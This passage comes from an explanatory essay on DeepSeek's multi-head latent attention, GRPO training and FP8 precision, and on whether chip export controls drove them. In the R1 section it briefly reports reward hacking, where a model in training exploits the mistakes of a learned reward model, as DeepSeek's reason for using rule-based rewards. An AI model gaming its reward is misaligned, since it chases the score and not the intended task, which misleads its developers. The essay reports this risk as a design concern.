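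(Pₜ qᵢ) · (Pⱼ Kᵢ cⱼ) = qᵢ · (Pⱼ₋ₜ Kᵢ cⱼ).

A rotation now comes between the query and Kᵢ, and it differs for every earlier token. No single folded matrix works for all of those tokens, so the chip would have to go back to rebuilding keys. DeepSeek therefore left the content keys unrotated and put the position information into r, which adds only 64 numbers per token because all heads share it.

### How much memory it saves

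V3 has 61 layers and stores each number in two bytes, so its cache takes up

(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token.

The next table compares this with what V3 would need under the other designs, assuming 128 heads with keys and values of 128 numbers each. The last column gives the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches.

| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache per token | Operations per byte |
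|---|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head attention | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 1 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 KB | 16 |
| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | about 240 |
| Multi-query | 256 | 31 KB | 128 |

MLA needs 1/57 of the memory of full multi-head attention, a ratio that *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) also gives. But hardly anyone was still building large models with full multi-head attention by 2024, so grouped-query attention is the fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues report a cache of 70 KB for V3, compared with 328 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. Llama's cache is 7.3 times as large as V3's, but part of the difference comes from Llama having more layers (126). Per layer, its cache is 3.6 times as large.

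The smaller cache requires more arithmetic. After folding, each head compares lists of 576 numbers, instead of 128 in ordinary attention, and the total work per earlier token is 4.25 times as much. In V3, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a conversation reaches about 5,000 tokens, according to Ege Erdil's Epoch AI essay *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. For Llama 3 70B, that point comes at about 50,000 tokens. The extra work adds almost no time on an H100, since the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Zadouri and colleagues measured MLA at 610 trillion operations per second on that chip, close to the point where arithmetic becomes the limit.

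### Whether quality suffers

In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in its V2 paper, grouped-query attention did worse than full multi-head attention, and MLA did as well or better. Erdil is unsure how far to trust these tests. Two academic groups have since trained small models that differ in their attention design. The table gives the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The first four rows come from Zadouri and colleagues at Princeton and the last from Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*. The test text differs, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

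| Parameters | Full multi-head | Multi-query | Grouped-query | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 million | 16.72 | 16.97 | 16.58 | 16.32 |
| 433 million | 12.98 | 13.07 | 12.92 | 12.56 |
| 876 million | 11.50 | 11.41 | 11.34 | 11.36 |
| 1.47 billion | 10.31 | – | 10.20 | 10.26 |
| 2.9 billion | – | – | 14.14 | 13.73 |

MLA beats full multi-head attention in every row that has both, but its results against grouped-query attention are mixed. At 1.47 billion parameters, MLA had slightly worse perplexity and averaged 59.1% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 60.2% for grouped-query attention, though its cache was only a little over half as large. At 2.9 billion, MLA was ahead on both perplexity and benchmarks. Grouped-query attention also beat full multi-head attention in all four Princeton comparisons. This contradicts, at least for small models, DeepSeek's finding that grouped-query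 attention lowers quality.

MLA seems to need more tuning than grouped-query attention. When Zadouri and colleagues lengthened the position key in the 876-million-parameter model from 32 numbers to 48, its average benchmark score rose from 56.7% to 57.8%, from slightly below grouped-query attention to clearly above it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, has heard from colleagues that grouped-query attention is easier to get right below about 100 billion parameters. He notes that the Indian company Sarvam used it for a 30-billion-parameter model and MLA for a 105-billion-parameter one. None of the academic tests used a model anywhere near 100 billion parameters, so the evidence that MLA is better for large models still comes mostly from DeepSeek's experiments and other companies' choices.

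MLA's cache is also harder to split across chips. With grouped-query attention, tensor parallelism can give each chip some of the groups and the matching part of the cache. In MLA, all heads need the same latent vector, so every chip has to hold a full copy. On four chips, the cache for grouped-query attention with eight groups takes up slightly less memory per chip than MLA's. Both academic groups designed variants that split the latent vector. In serving tests on eight H100s, the Princeton version produced up to twice as many tokens per second as MLA, and Liu and colleagues report that theirs generates text 2.8 times as fast.

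### Did the chip shortage lead to it?

MLA saves memory and memory bandwidth, and the H800 had as much of both as the H100. The controls may be indirectly connected to MLA, since its main drawback matters less to a lab that avoids tensor parallelism because of slow NVLink. But that would only have made MLA easier to adopt, and would not have been a reason to invent it.

The H20 is an even worse fit. It has fast memory and little arithmetic, while MLA uses extra arithmetic to save memory traffic. Suppose that V3 is writing one token in a 100,000-token conversation and that a single chip handles all the attention. The chip has to fetch the cache and do the arithmetic on it, and whichever takes longer sets the minimum time. With the chips' 16-bit speeds, the minimums are:

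| | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 7.5 ms | 6.2 ms |
| MLA | 2.1 ms | 11.5 ms |

MLA is 3.6 times as fast as grouped-query attention on the H800, but on the H20 it takes nearly twice as long. Its smaller cache still leaves room for more users on the H20. *GQLA* (2026) proposes a version of MLA that can run in either a folded or an expanded form, so engineers can pick the one that suits the chip's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth. DeepSeek can't have designed MLA for the H20, since that chip only entered mass production in the second quarter of 2024, about when V2 came out.

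A general shortage of chips is a more plausible motive. If a chip has 40 gigabytes free for the cache, V3 can hold seventeen conversations of 32,000 tokens with MLA but only five with eight-group attention. That would be useful to a company with few chips, but also to any other company that pays for its chips. Zhao and colleagues justify MLA by an industry-wide problem. They write that models' need for memory grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%.

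DeepSeek's V2 cost one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, according to the introduction to a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang said that DeepSeek's costs had fallen while it was exploring new model designs, and that it set its prices slightly above cost. On this account, the low price was a result of the research and doesn't show that cheap serving was the aim. Prices also exaggerate the technical savings. DeepSeek later charged $2.20 per million tokens for R1 while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1, and Erdil attributes most of that gap to profit margins.

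Liang also said that MLA began when a young researcher, reviewing how attention mechanisms had developed, "just thought to design an alternative." So the idea seems to have come from studying earlier designs. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Elsewhere in the interview, Liang said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get more capability out of limited resources. He also complained about the chip ban when asked about raising funds, but he didn't connect it with MLA.

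MLA appeared nineteen months after the first controls, so they could have influenced it. But the problem it addresses did not come from the controls. Shazeer had identified memory bandwidth as the limit on how fast models generate text in 2019, while working for a company with plenty of chips. The reordering that makes folding possible was also familiar in the United States. McCormick (2025) traces this view of attention to interpretability research by Chris Olah and Anthropic, which was meant to explain models, not to speed them up.

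Still, no American lab is known to have combined these pieces before DeepSeek did. The alternatives that *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) lists, such as tensor product attention and multi-matrix factorization attention, date from 2025. An American lab could have developed something similar without publishing it. In 2024, Liang thought the best Chinese models needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their structure and training methods were weaker, so he evidently didn't assume DeepSeek was ahead. On the public record, though, MLA is a better candidate for a divergent discovery than anything DeepSeek did to work around slow links.

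Alibaba was under the same controls as DeepSeek, but it used grouped-query attention in Qwen-2.5, which came out after DeepSeek had published MLA. This counts against the controls as the main cause, though Alibaba had more chips and perhaps felt less pressure. But Mistral, the small lab outside the embargo, had also settled for grouped-query attention. An AI researcher quoted in the introduction to Liang's interview offers a different explanation: hardly anyone had successfully changed the attention mechanism, and most managers would have lacked the confidence to approve such a project. DeepSeek assigned a team to it for several months.

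## What does GRPO save, and who else found it?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) saves memory during training, whereas MLA saves it when a finished model answers users. GRPO does this by eliminating a second model that the older method needs. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 and used it to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

### The value model

A language model first learns by predicting text people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

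Half marks on a question is a good result only if the model usually scores lower on it. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is an estimate of the model's usual score on that question, and the difference is called the answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

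Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, takes its baseline from another neural network, the value model. At every token, the value model predicts the reward the answer will get. If the prediction drops sharply at one token, that token can get a negative advantage even if the rest of the answer is good.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. They object to the value model because it is usually about as large as the policy. They add that it is hard to train, because the scorer usually rewards only the last token, while the value model has to be accurate at every token.

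*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO typically needs up to four models in memory at once. The table gives rough memory figures for a policy with 7 billion parameters, leaving out intermediate results. It assumes 2 bytes per parameter for a fixed model and 16 for a model in training, which also has to store gradients and optimiser state.

| Model | What it does | Memory | In PPO | In GRPO |
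|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the answers | 112 GB | yes | yes |
| Value model | predicts the reward | 112 GB | yes | no |
| Reward model | scores the answers | 14 GB | yes | yes |
| Reference model | keeps the policy from drifting | 14 GB | yes | yes |
| Total | | | 252 GB | 140 GB |

By this estimate, GRPO removes 44% of the total. For a policy the size of V3, a value model would need about 10,700 gigabytes of memory, about as much as 134 H800s have.

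### How GRPO replaces it

In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline. If there are G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards).

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ }.

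Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i. ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated policy gives token t, divided by the probability the policy gave it when the answer was generated. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so moving the policy further in a single update doesn't increase the objective. Dᵢₜ measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The clipping comes from PPO, which also penalises drift but subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO differs from PPO mainly in how it calculates Aᵢ.

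Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) is an older method that also needs no value model. It subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward, without dividing the result. Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
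|---|---|---|
| The right answer | (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Each wrong answer | (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 | 0 − 0.33 = −0.33 |

GRPO's figure is 1.73 times RLOO's in both rows. Every group with mixed rewards has such a factor:

GRPO advantage = RLOO advantage × (G − 1) ÷ (G × s),

where s is the standard deviation. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that dividing RLOO's advantages by their own spread gives exactly GRPO's. For any one question, the two formulas therefore push the model in the same direction, and only the size of the push differs.

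The factor matters because a model learns from many questions at once. For a group of 64 answers, the factor is 2.0 on a medium question, where half are right, and 7.9 on a hard one, where only one is right. Compared with RLOO, GRPO therefore increases the weight of the hard question about four times as much as that of the medium one. It does the same for a very easy question with only one wrong answer.

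Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation for 215,608 maths problems, based on how often Llama 3.1 8B had solved each one. If groups were very large, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. With eight answers per group, that share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0% in their simulation. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of questions reached a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without. But the simulation didn't involve a language model, and it represented each of its 6,000 questions by a single adjustable number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make training unstable.

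If the answers to a question are all wrong or all right, their rewards are equal and comparing them gives no training signal, whichever formula is used. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% with eight answers per question and 17% with 64. A question that the model solves one time in twenty needs 69 answers to give 95% of the signal that a very large group would.

### The DeepSeekMath experiment

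DeepSeek first tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on worked solutions to maths problems. The GRPO training set contained about 144,000 questions. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a separate reward model scored them. One pass through the set would produce about 9.2 million answers.

Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test, although all the training questions were in English.

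Shao and colleagues then found that when the model answered a question many times, its most common answer was right more often than before the training, but the chance that at least one answer was right had not improved. They concluded that the training had made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already find, and probably hadn't improved its underlying ability.

These scores show that reinforcement learning helped, but not that GRPO was better than PPO. In a smaller test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat a method that trains only on correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning model, compares GRPO with PPO, and the result depends on a PPO setting called λ. The lower λ is, the more PPO relies on the value model's predictions instead of the answer's actual reward. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH at the usual λ of 0.95,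 but came close at 1.0, where the value model only supplies a baseline.

Ahmadian and colleagues had found the same pattern on a different task, training models to give answers that people prefer. The reward fell as they lowered λ. If PPO works best when it relies least on the value model, a lab loses little by removing that model.

### GRPO's part in R1

R1 grew out of an experiment called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to V3's base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, the company's earlier reinforcement learning had depended heavily on supervised data, which took a long time to collect. DeepSeek wanted to see whether a model could learn to reason without that data, so its stated motive was a shortage of training examples.

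DeepSeek replaced the reward model with fixed rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags, as Wang and Kantarcioglu describe. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model because the model being trained might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). Using rules also saved the memory that a reward model would have taken.

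R1-Zero's reasoning improved steadily during training, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages that alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. One stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and role-playing. The company also tried a search method that relied on a value model, but abandoned it, partly because the value model was hard to train. This difficulty gave DeepSeek a reason unrelated to memory for avoiding value models.

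Other teams have reproduced much of R1's success without GRPO. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, that used ordinary PPO and found it stable. Another, Logic-RL, compared three methods and found PPO clearly more accurate than GRPO, which came last. But GRPO worked well for several teams, including Xiaomi's.

GRPO made R1 cheaper to train, but it doesn't seem to explain why the training worked. The base model was probably more important. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran V3's base model on 500 maths questions and found that its answers already included self-checks and corrections before any reinforcement learning.

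### Who else dropped the value model

The idea of using a model's other answers as a baseline is older than DeepSeek. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) traces this method, known as RLOO, to work by Salimans and Knowles in 2014. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), Kool, van Hoof and Welling used it to train a model on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They sampled several routes for each set, which gave them a baseline without having to learn one, and the model needed much less data. Kool and Welling worked at the University of Amsterdam and were not affected by any chip embargo.

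*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removed the value model from language-model training in October 2023, four months before DeepSeekMath. Its baseline is the reward for the answer the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. Li and colleagues calculated that removing the value model saves about half of PPO's memory. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on eight 40-gigabyte A100s, PPO ran out of memory but ReMax did not. However, they worked mainly in Shenzhen and Nanjing, under the same export controls as DeepSeek. ReMax therefore weakens DeepSeek's claim to be first, but it can't show that a lab with free access to chips would have had the idea.

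Ahmadian and colleagues worked at Cohere, a Canadian company that could buy any chip Nvidia sold. They published *Back to Basics* in February 2024, the same month as DeepSeekMath. The paper took RLOO from Kool's paper and argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models. PPO was designed to prevent large, unstable updates, which are a danger when a model starts from random parameters. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much steadier. In Cohere's tests on summaries and helpful replies, even plain REINFORCE beat PPO, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat PPO on every dataset and model.

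Shao and colleagues cite none of this work, so they may well have discovered GRPO independently. But the part that saves memory had already been published, and Cohere's researchers found it without relying on DeepSeek's work.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, also preceded R1. Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote on X in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His remark supports the view that the two labs discovered large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in parallel, but OpenAI has not published o1's training algorithm, so it is unknown whether OpenAI used anything like GRPO. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, Moonshot AI released Kimi 1.5, trained in a similar way, on the same day as R1.

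Chen's word "independently" matters because some people suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on o1's outputs. DeepSeek denied this to its paper's referees. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the researcher Lewis Tunstall could not rule it out completely, but thought other labs' replications showed the method could work without such data.

### Corrections and successors

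Liu and colleagues, from the Singapore lab that had simplified DualPipe, found two flaws in GRPO in March 2025. One is the division by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. The other is the division by Lᵢ, the length of the answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and 100 tokens, each token gets a penalty of 0.0058. If the answer has 1,000 tokens, the penalty per token is a tenth of that. The model therefore learns to make its wrong answers longer.

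R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to think more deeply. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's formula may have caused some of the growth. They add that popular open-source versions of PPO had the same flaw before GRPO appeared.

Their version, "Dr. GRPO" (for "GRPO done right"), leaves out both divisions, so the advantage is the reward minus the group average. This equals RLOO's advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, a constant that a small change in the learning rate would cancel. The correction therefore returned GRPO's advantage to the formula that Kool and colleagues had used in 2019. Using Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME 2024, a hard high-school competition, in 27 hours on eight A100s.

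Several Chinese companies made further changes in 2025:

- DAPO, from ByteDance, counts every token equally, allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, and replaces questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO learned fastest but had to generate 3.5 times as many answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that replacing questions added about 25% to the computing time and didn't improve accuracy.
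- GSPO, from Alibaba, calculates the probability ratio ρ for the answer as a whole instead of for each token. This makes training steadier for mixture-of-experts models, where a small update can send a token to different experts and change its probability abruptly.
- CISPO, from the start-up MiniMax, addresses a side effect of clipping. In PPO and GRPO, a token whose ratio goes past the limit can stop contributing to the update. CISPO caps the token's weight and keeps it in.

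None of the three brings back the value model. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, still advises starting with plain GRPO and adding Dr. GRPO's or DAPO's fixes when a specific problem appears. It suggests that switching to RLOO would help little, describing RLOO as "slightly cleaner, not different in kind."

### Memory saved, computing spent

The resource test gives little reason to think GRPO was a response to export controls. GRPO most clearly saves memory, which Nvidia had not cut on the H800. The saving was also small when DeepSeek developed the method. By the rough figures above, a 7-billion-parameter model needs at least four 80-gigabyte chips with PPO and at least two with GRPO, and DeepSeek had more than 10,000 chips. Using half as many chips per experiment would still have let its researchers run more experiments, but that would help any lab.

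GRPO also uses computing power to save memory. It avoids running and training the value model, but it needs at least two answers to every question, and DeepSeekMath used 64. Ahmadian and colleagues identify extra sampling time as a drawback of RLOO too. A lab can keep the total number of answers constant by using fewer questions, but the model then trains on a less varied set. Whether GRPO helps a lab short of computing power depends on how many answers the lab samples. The H20's fast memory would suit this sampling, but the chip came out after DeepSeek had published GRPO.

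The timing and independence tests both point to a parallel discovery. GRPO appeared sixteen months after the first controls, but the baseline it uses goes back at least to 2019, and Cohere adapted that baseline to language models in the same month as DeepSeek. Cohere was a start-up with its own reasons to economise, so it isn't a perfect stand-in for a lab with unlimited chips, but its work shows that a lab could want to remove the value model without being subject to export controls.

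Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek justify GRPO by saying that the value model uses a lot of memory and computation and is hard to train, and that reward models are also usually trained by comparing answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* recommends GRPO especially for training large models "with constrained resources", which could refer to export controls but also describes most companies and universities. At Cohere, Ahmadian and colleagues also objected that PPO kept too many models in memory and needed an expert to tune it.

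## How did DeepSeek train in 8-bit precision, and who had tried before?

A lab can save memory by leaving out a whole model, as GRPO does, or by storing each number in fewer bits. Most labs train large models in BF16, a 16-bit format, and keep a few sensitive quantities in 32 bits. For V3, DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format.

Zhao and colleagues point out that FP8 halves both the memory that V3's parameters need and the traffic for sending a token to its experts. FP8 also doubles multiplication speed on Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values, and the numbers in a model vary enormously in size.

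### Range and precision

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold an exponent, which sets the rough size, and the rest hold a fraction, which fills in the digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps. The two standard 8-bit formats come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) and are named for how they divide the bits. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, while E5M2 has five and two.

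| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Next value after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.008 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |

Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for parameters and for activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. They recommend E5M2 for gradients.

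The smallest positive number in E4M3 is about 0.00195, and the largest is 448. To use this range well, the software multiplies the numbers by a scale factor that turns the largest one into 448, and divides by the same factor afterwards. Each matrix usually gets a single factor.

### How one outlier spoils a matrix

Suppose the largest number in a matrix is 448, so the scale factor is 1, and another part of the matrix contains the four small numbers below. The middle column shows the result of storing them in E4M3 with the shared factor. The last column shows the result when the small numbers have their own factor, 448 ÷ 0.007 = 64,000.

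| Original | One scale for the matrix | Own scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0 | 0.00081 |
| 0.0013 | 0.00195 | 0.00125 |
| 0.0030 | 0.00391 | 0.0030 |
| 0.0070 | 0.00781 | 0.0070 |

With the shared factor, the first number becomes zero and the second is 50% too large. If the four numbers have their own factor, none is off by more than 4%.

DeepSeek therefore scales small groups of numbers separately. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes tiles of 1 × 128 for activations (128 neighbouring numbers from one token) and blocks of 128 × 128 for parameters. Each token's 7,168 numbers get 56 scale factors, and an outlier can spoil only the other 127 numbers in its tile. The software finds the largest number in each tile directly, whereas earlier FP8 systems estimated it from previous training steps. Because numbers within a small group differ less in size, DeepSeek could use the more precise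 E4M3 format everywhere, even for gradients.

The backward pass needs some matrices with their rows and columns swapped, so the software must regroup the numbers from 1 × 128 tiles into 128 × 1 tiles and rescale them. Square blocks would avoid this, so DeepSeek tried them for the calculation that passes gradients back from layer to layer. In a run of about 300 billion tokens, a model with 16 billion parameters diverged, meaning its training broke down. DeepSeek suspects that gradients vary too much between tokens for 128 tokens to share a scale.

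### Adding up the products

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands. Zhao and colleagues report that Hopper chips keep only 13 fraction bits when they add the products of 8-bit numbers. Once a running total passes 1,024, it can change only in steps of 0.125, so repeatedly adding 0.1 has no effect. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%.

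To fix this, DeepSeek moves the running total to another part of the chip after every 128 products and continues the sum there in 32 bits. Since a tile is also 128 long, the chip can apply the scale factors at the same time. The transfer takes time, but an H800 can work on two batches of products at once, multiplying for one while it moves totals for the other. Zhao and colleagues still consider this copying wasteful and ask chip makers to build finer scaling and more exact sums into the hardware.

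DeepSeek kept some parts of V3 in 16 or 32 bits: attention, the routers that pick experts, the normalisation steps, and the first and last layers, which turn tokens into numbers and back. It used a custom 12-bit format for one set of activations that attention reuses. The experts also send their results back in 16 bits, so FP8 cuts traffic over the whole round trip by only a quarter.

### How DeepSeek tested it

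DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. It trained one, with 16 billion parameters, on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other, with about 230 billion, on 0.9 trillion. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats. According to the V3 report, this difference is well within the random variation of training.

DeepSeek never trained V3 itself in 16 bits for comparison. Zhao and colleagues say that testing every technique at full scale would have cost too much, so the company checked each one on smaller models and then combined them in a single large run. V3 has almost three times as many parameters as the larger test model and was trained on sixteen times as many tokens. The main evidence that 8-bit training works for a run that long is that V3's training finished without an unrecoverable loss spike and the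 model performed well.

### LogFMT

The results that experts send back still used 16 bits, and DeepSeek looked for a smaller format that would be accurate enough for them. Zhao and colleagues describe one called LogFMT. For each tile of 128 numbers, it takes the logarithm of every number's absolute value and spaces the available codes evenly between the smallest logarithm and the largest. With n bits, one of them for the sign, the spacing is

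step = (largest log − smallest log) ÷ (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2).

With 8 bits, LogFMT has 126 steps between the smallest and largest numbers in a tile. If the largest is 1,000 times the smallest, each step is an increase of 5.6%. In E4M3 the steps are between 6.7% and 12.5% over most of the range, so LogFMT is more precise for such a tile. LogFMT can also adapt its range to each tile.

DeepSeek tested LogFMT, a logarithmic format, on models with about 7 billion parameters. With 8 bits it gave better training accuracy than either FP8 format, and with 10 bits it was about as good as BF16. But Hopper chips are slow at logarithms and exponentials, and they can multiply only standard formats, so they would have to convert every number twice. Building the conversion into the expert exchanges could have added 50 to 100% overhead, and DeepSeek dropped the format. Micikevicius and colleagues had noted in 2022 that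 several logarithmic formats existed but nobody had adopted them, because the benefits didn't justify new hardware.

### Earlier 8-bit training

Researchers had been training image and translation models in 8 bits for several years when Micikevicius and colleagues at Nvidia, Arm and Intel tried it on large language models in September 2022. They simulated FP8 by rounding numbers to 8-bit values and doing the arithmetic in 16 bits. A GPT-style model with 22 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 7.24, against 7.21 in 16 bits. A model with 175 billion parameters had reached 6.68, against 6.65, three quarters of the way through training. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) lists several rival formats from other companies, including one from Tesla in 2021, and mentions a working group that was preparing an official standard.

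Nvidia built FP8 arithmetic into the H100 and supplied software for it, the Transformer Engine. According to *FP8-LM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), this software used FP8 only inside matrix multiplications and stored everything else in higher precision. In the paper's test with a 175-billion-parameter model, the Transformer Engine was faster than ordinary 16-bit training but used slightly more memory, 69.6 gigabytes per chip compared with 66.1.

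Peng and colleagues worked at Microsoft. They extended FP8 to the gradients, to part of the optimiser's records and to the traffic between chips. In storage they went further than DeepSeek did a year later, as the number of bytes per parameter shows:

| | Usual 16-bit training | FP8-LM | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise copy of the parameter | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Optimiser's records | 8 | 3 | 4 |
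| Total | 16 | 6 | 12 |

The Microsoft team trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The loss was almost the same as in BF16, and average scores on nine benchmarks fell from 58.4% to 58.0% for the smaller model and from 61.0% to 60.4% for the larger. For a model with 175 billion parameters, they report 39% less memory use and, with equal batch sizes, 21% faster training. In a separate run, they raised the speed gain to 75% by using some of the saved memory for larger batches.

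That run reached 677 trillion operations per second on each H100. V3 reached 432 trillion on each H800, less than half the chip's maximum speed even for 16-bit arithmetic. The two are hard to compare because V3 had to exchange tokens between experts and Microsoft's dense model did not, but DeepSeek clearly got much less than the full speed of FP8.

Character.AI, an American chatbot company, announced in June 2024 that it trained its models in 8 bits from the start, AINews reports. This was six months before V3 appeared, and the company was already serving customers with these models. It used int8, a format of evenly spaced whole numbers without an exponent. The models had 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters, according to Blockchain.News.

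DeepSeek's V3 report says the company was the first to validate FP8 training "on an extremely large-scale model." Zhao and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, claim only that no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before V3. The narrower claim is easier to defend. Microsoft's largest FP8 model was a test of the system and was trained on only 40 billion tokens, while V3 was trained on 370 times as many. But closed labs seldom reveal which formats they train in, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them had already trained a very large model in FP8.

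### Whether the controls explain it

Training in FP8 takes less memory, computation and bandwidth, all of which are scarce in a lab with too few chips, but none of these savings corresponds to what the October 2022 rule took away. The H800 kept its full 8-bit speed, and sending tokens to experts in 8-bit form mainly reduces traffic over InfiniBand, which H100 clusters also use. All Hopper chips sum FP8 products imprecisely, so a lab with H100s would have needed the same fix.

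The dates also count against the idea that export controls led to FP8 training. Nvidia, Arm and Intel published their FP8 formats a month before the first export rule, and Nvidia had already designed a chip to use them. The V3 report lists Microsoft's FP8 work among its inspirations, so DeepSeek was openly building on American research.

Fine-grained scaling also had a precursor. Bita Darvish Rouhani and colleagues published their "microscaling" formats, in which small groups of numbers share a scale, in October 2023. Nvidia then announced support for such formats in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, with even smaller groups than DeepSeek's. The V3 report acknowledges both and calls its own method "highly consistent" with microscaling. DeepSeek had written software that made Hopper chips do roughly what Blackwell would do in hardware. This was useful to anyone who owned Hopper chips,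 including the American labs in 2024.

DeepSeek says it used FP8 to speed up training, save memory and lower costs. It links its handling of tensor parallelism to regulation, but not its use of FP8. Scarcity may still have affected how much risk the company was willing to take. If Zhao and colleagues are right that V3 was the first open model of its kind, then Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B without FP8, although it had thousands of H100s. A lab with that many chips can accept running at half speed to be safe. But a failed run would have hurt DeepSeek more than Meta, and Character.AI took a similar risk without facing an embargo. On this evidence, the shortage may have made DeepSeek quicker to use 8-bit training at full scale, but American companies had already discovered the method.

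### From 8 bits to 4

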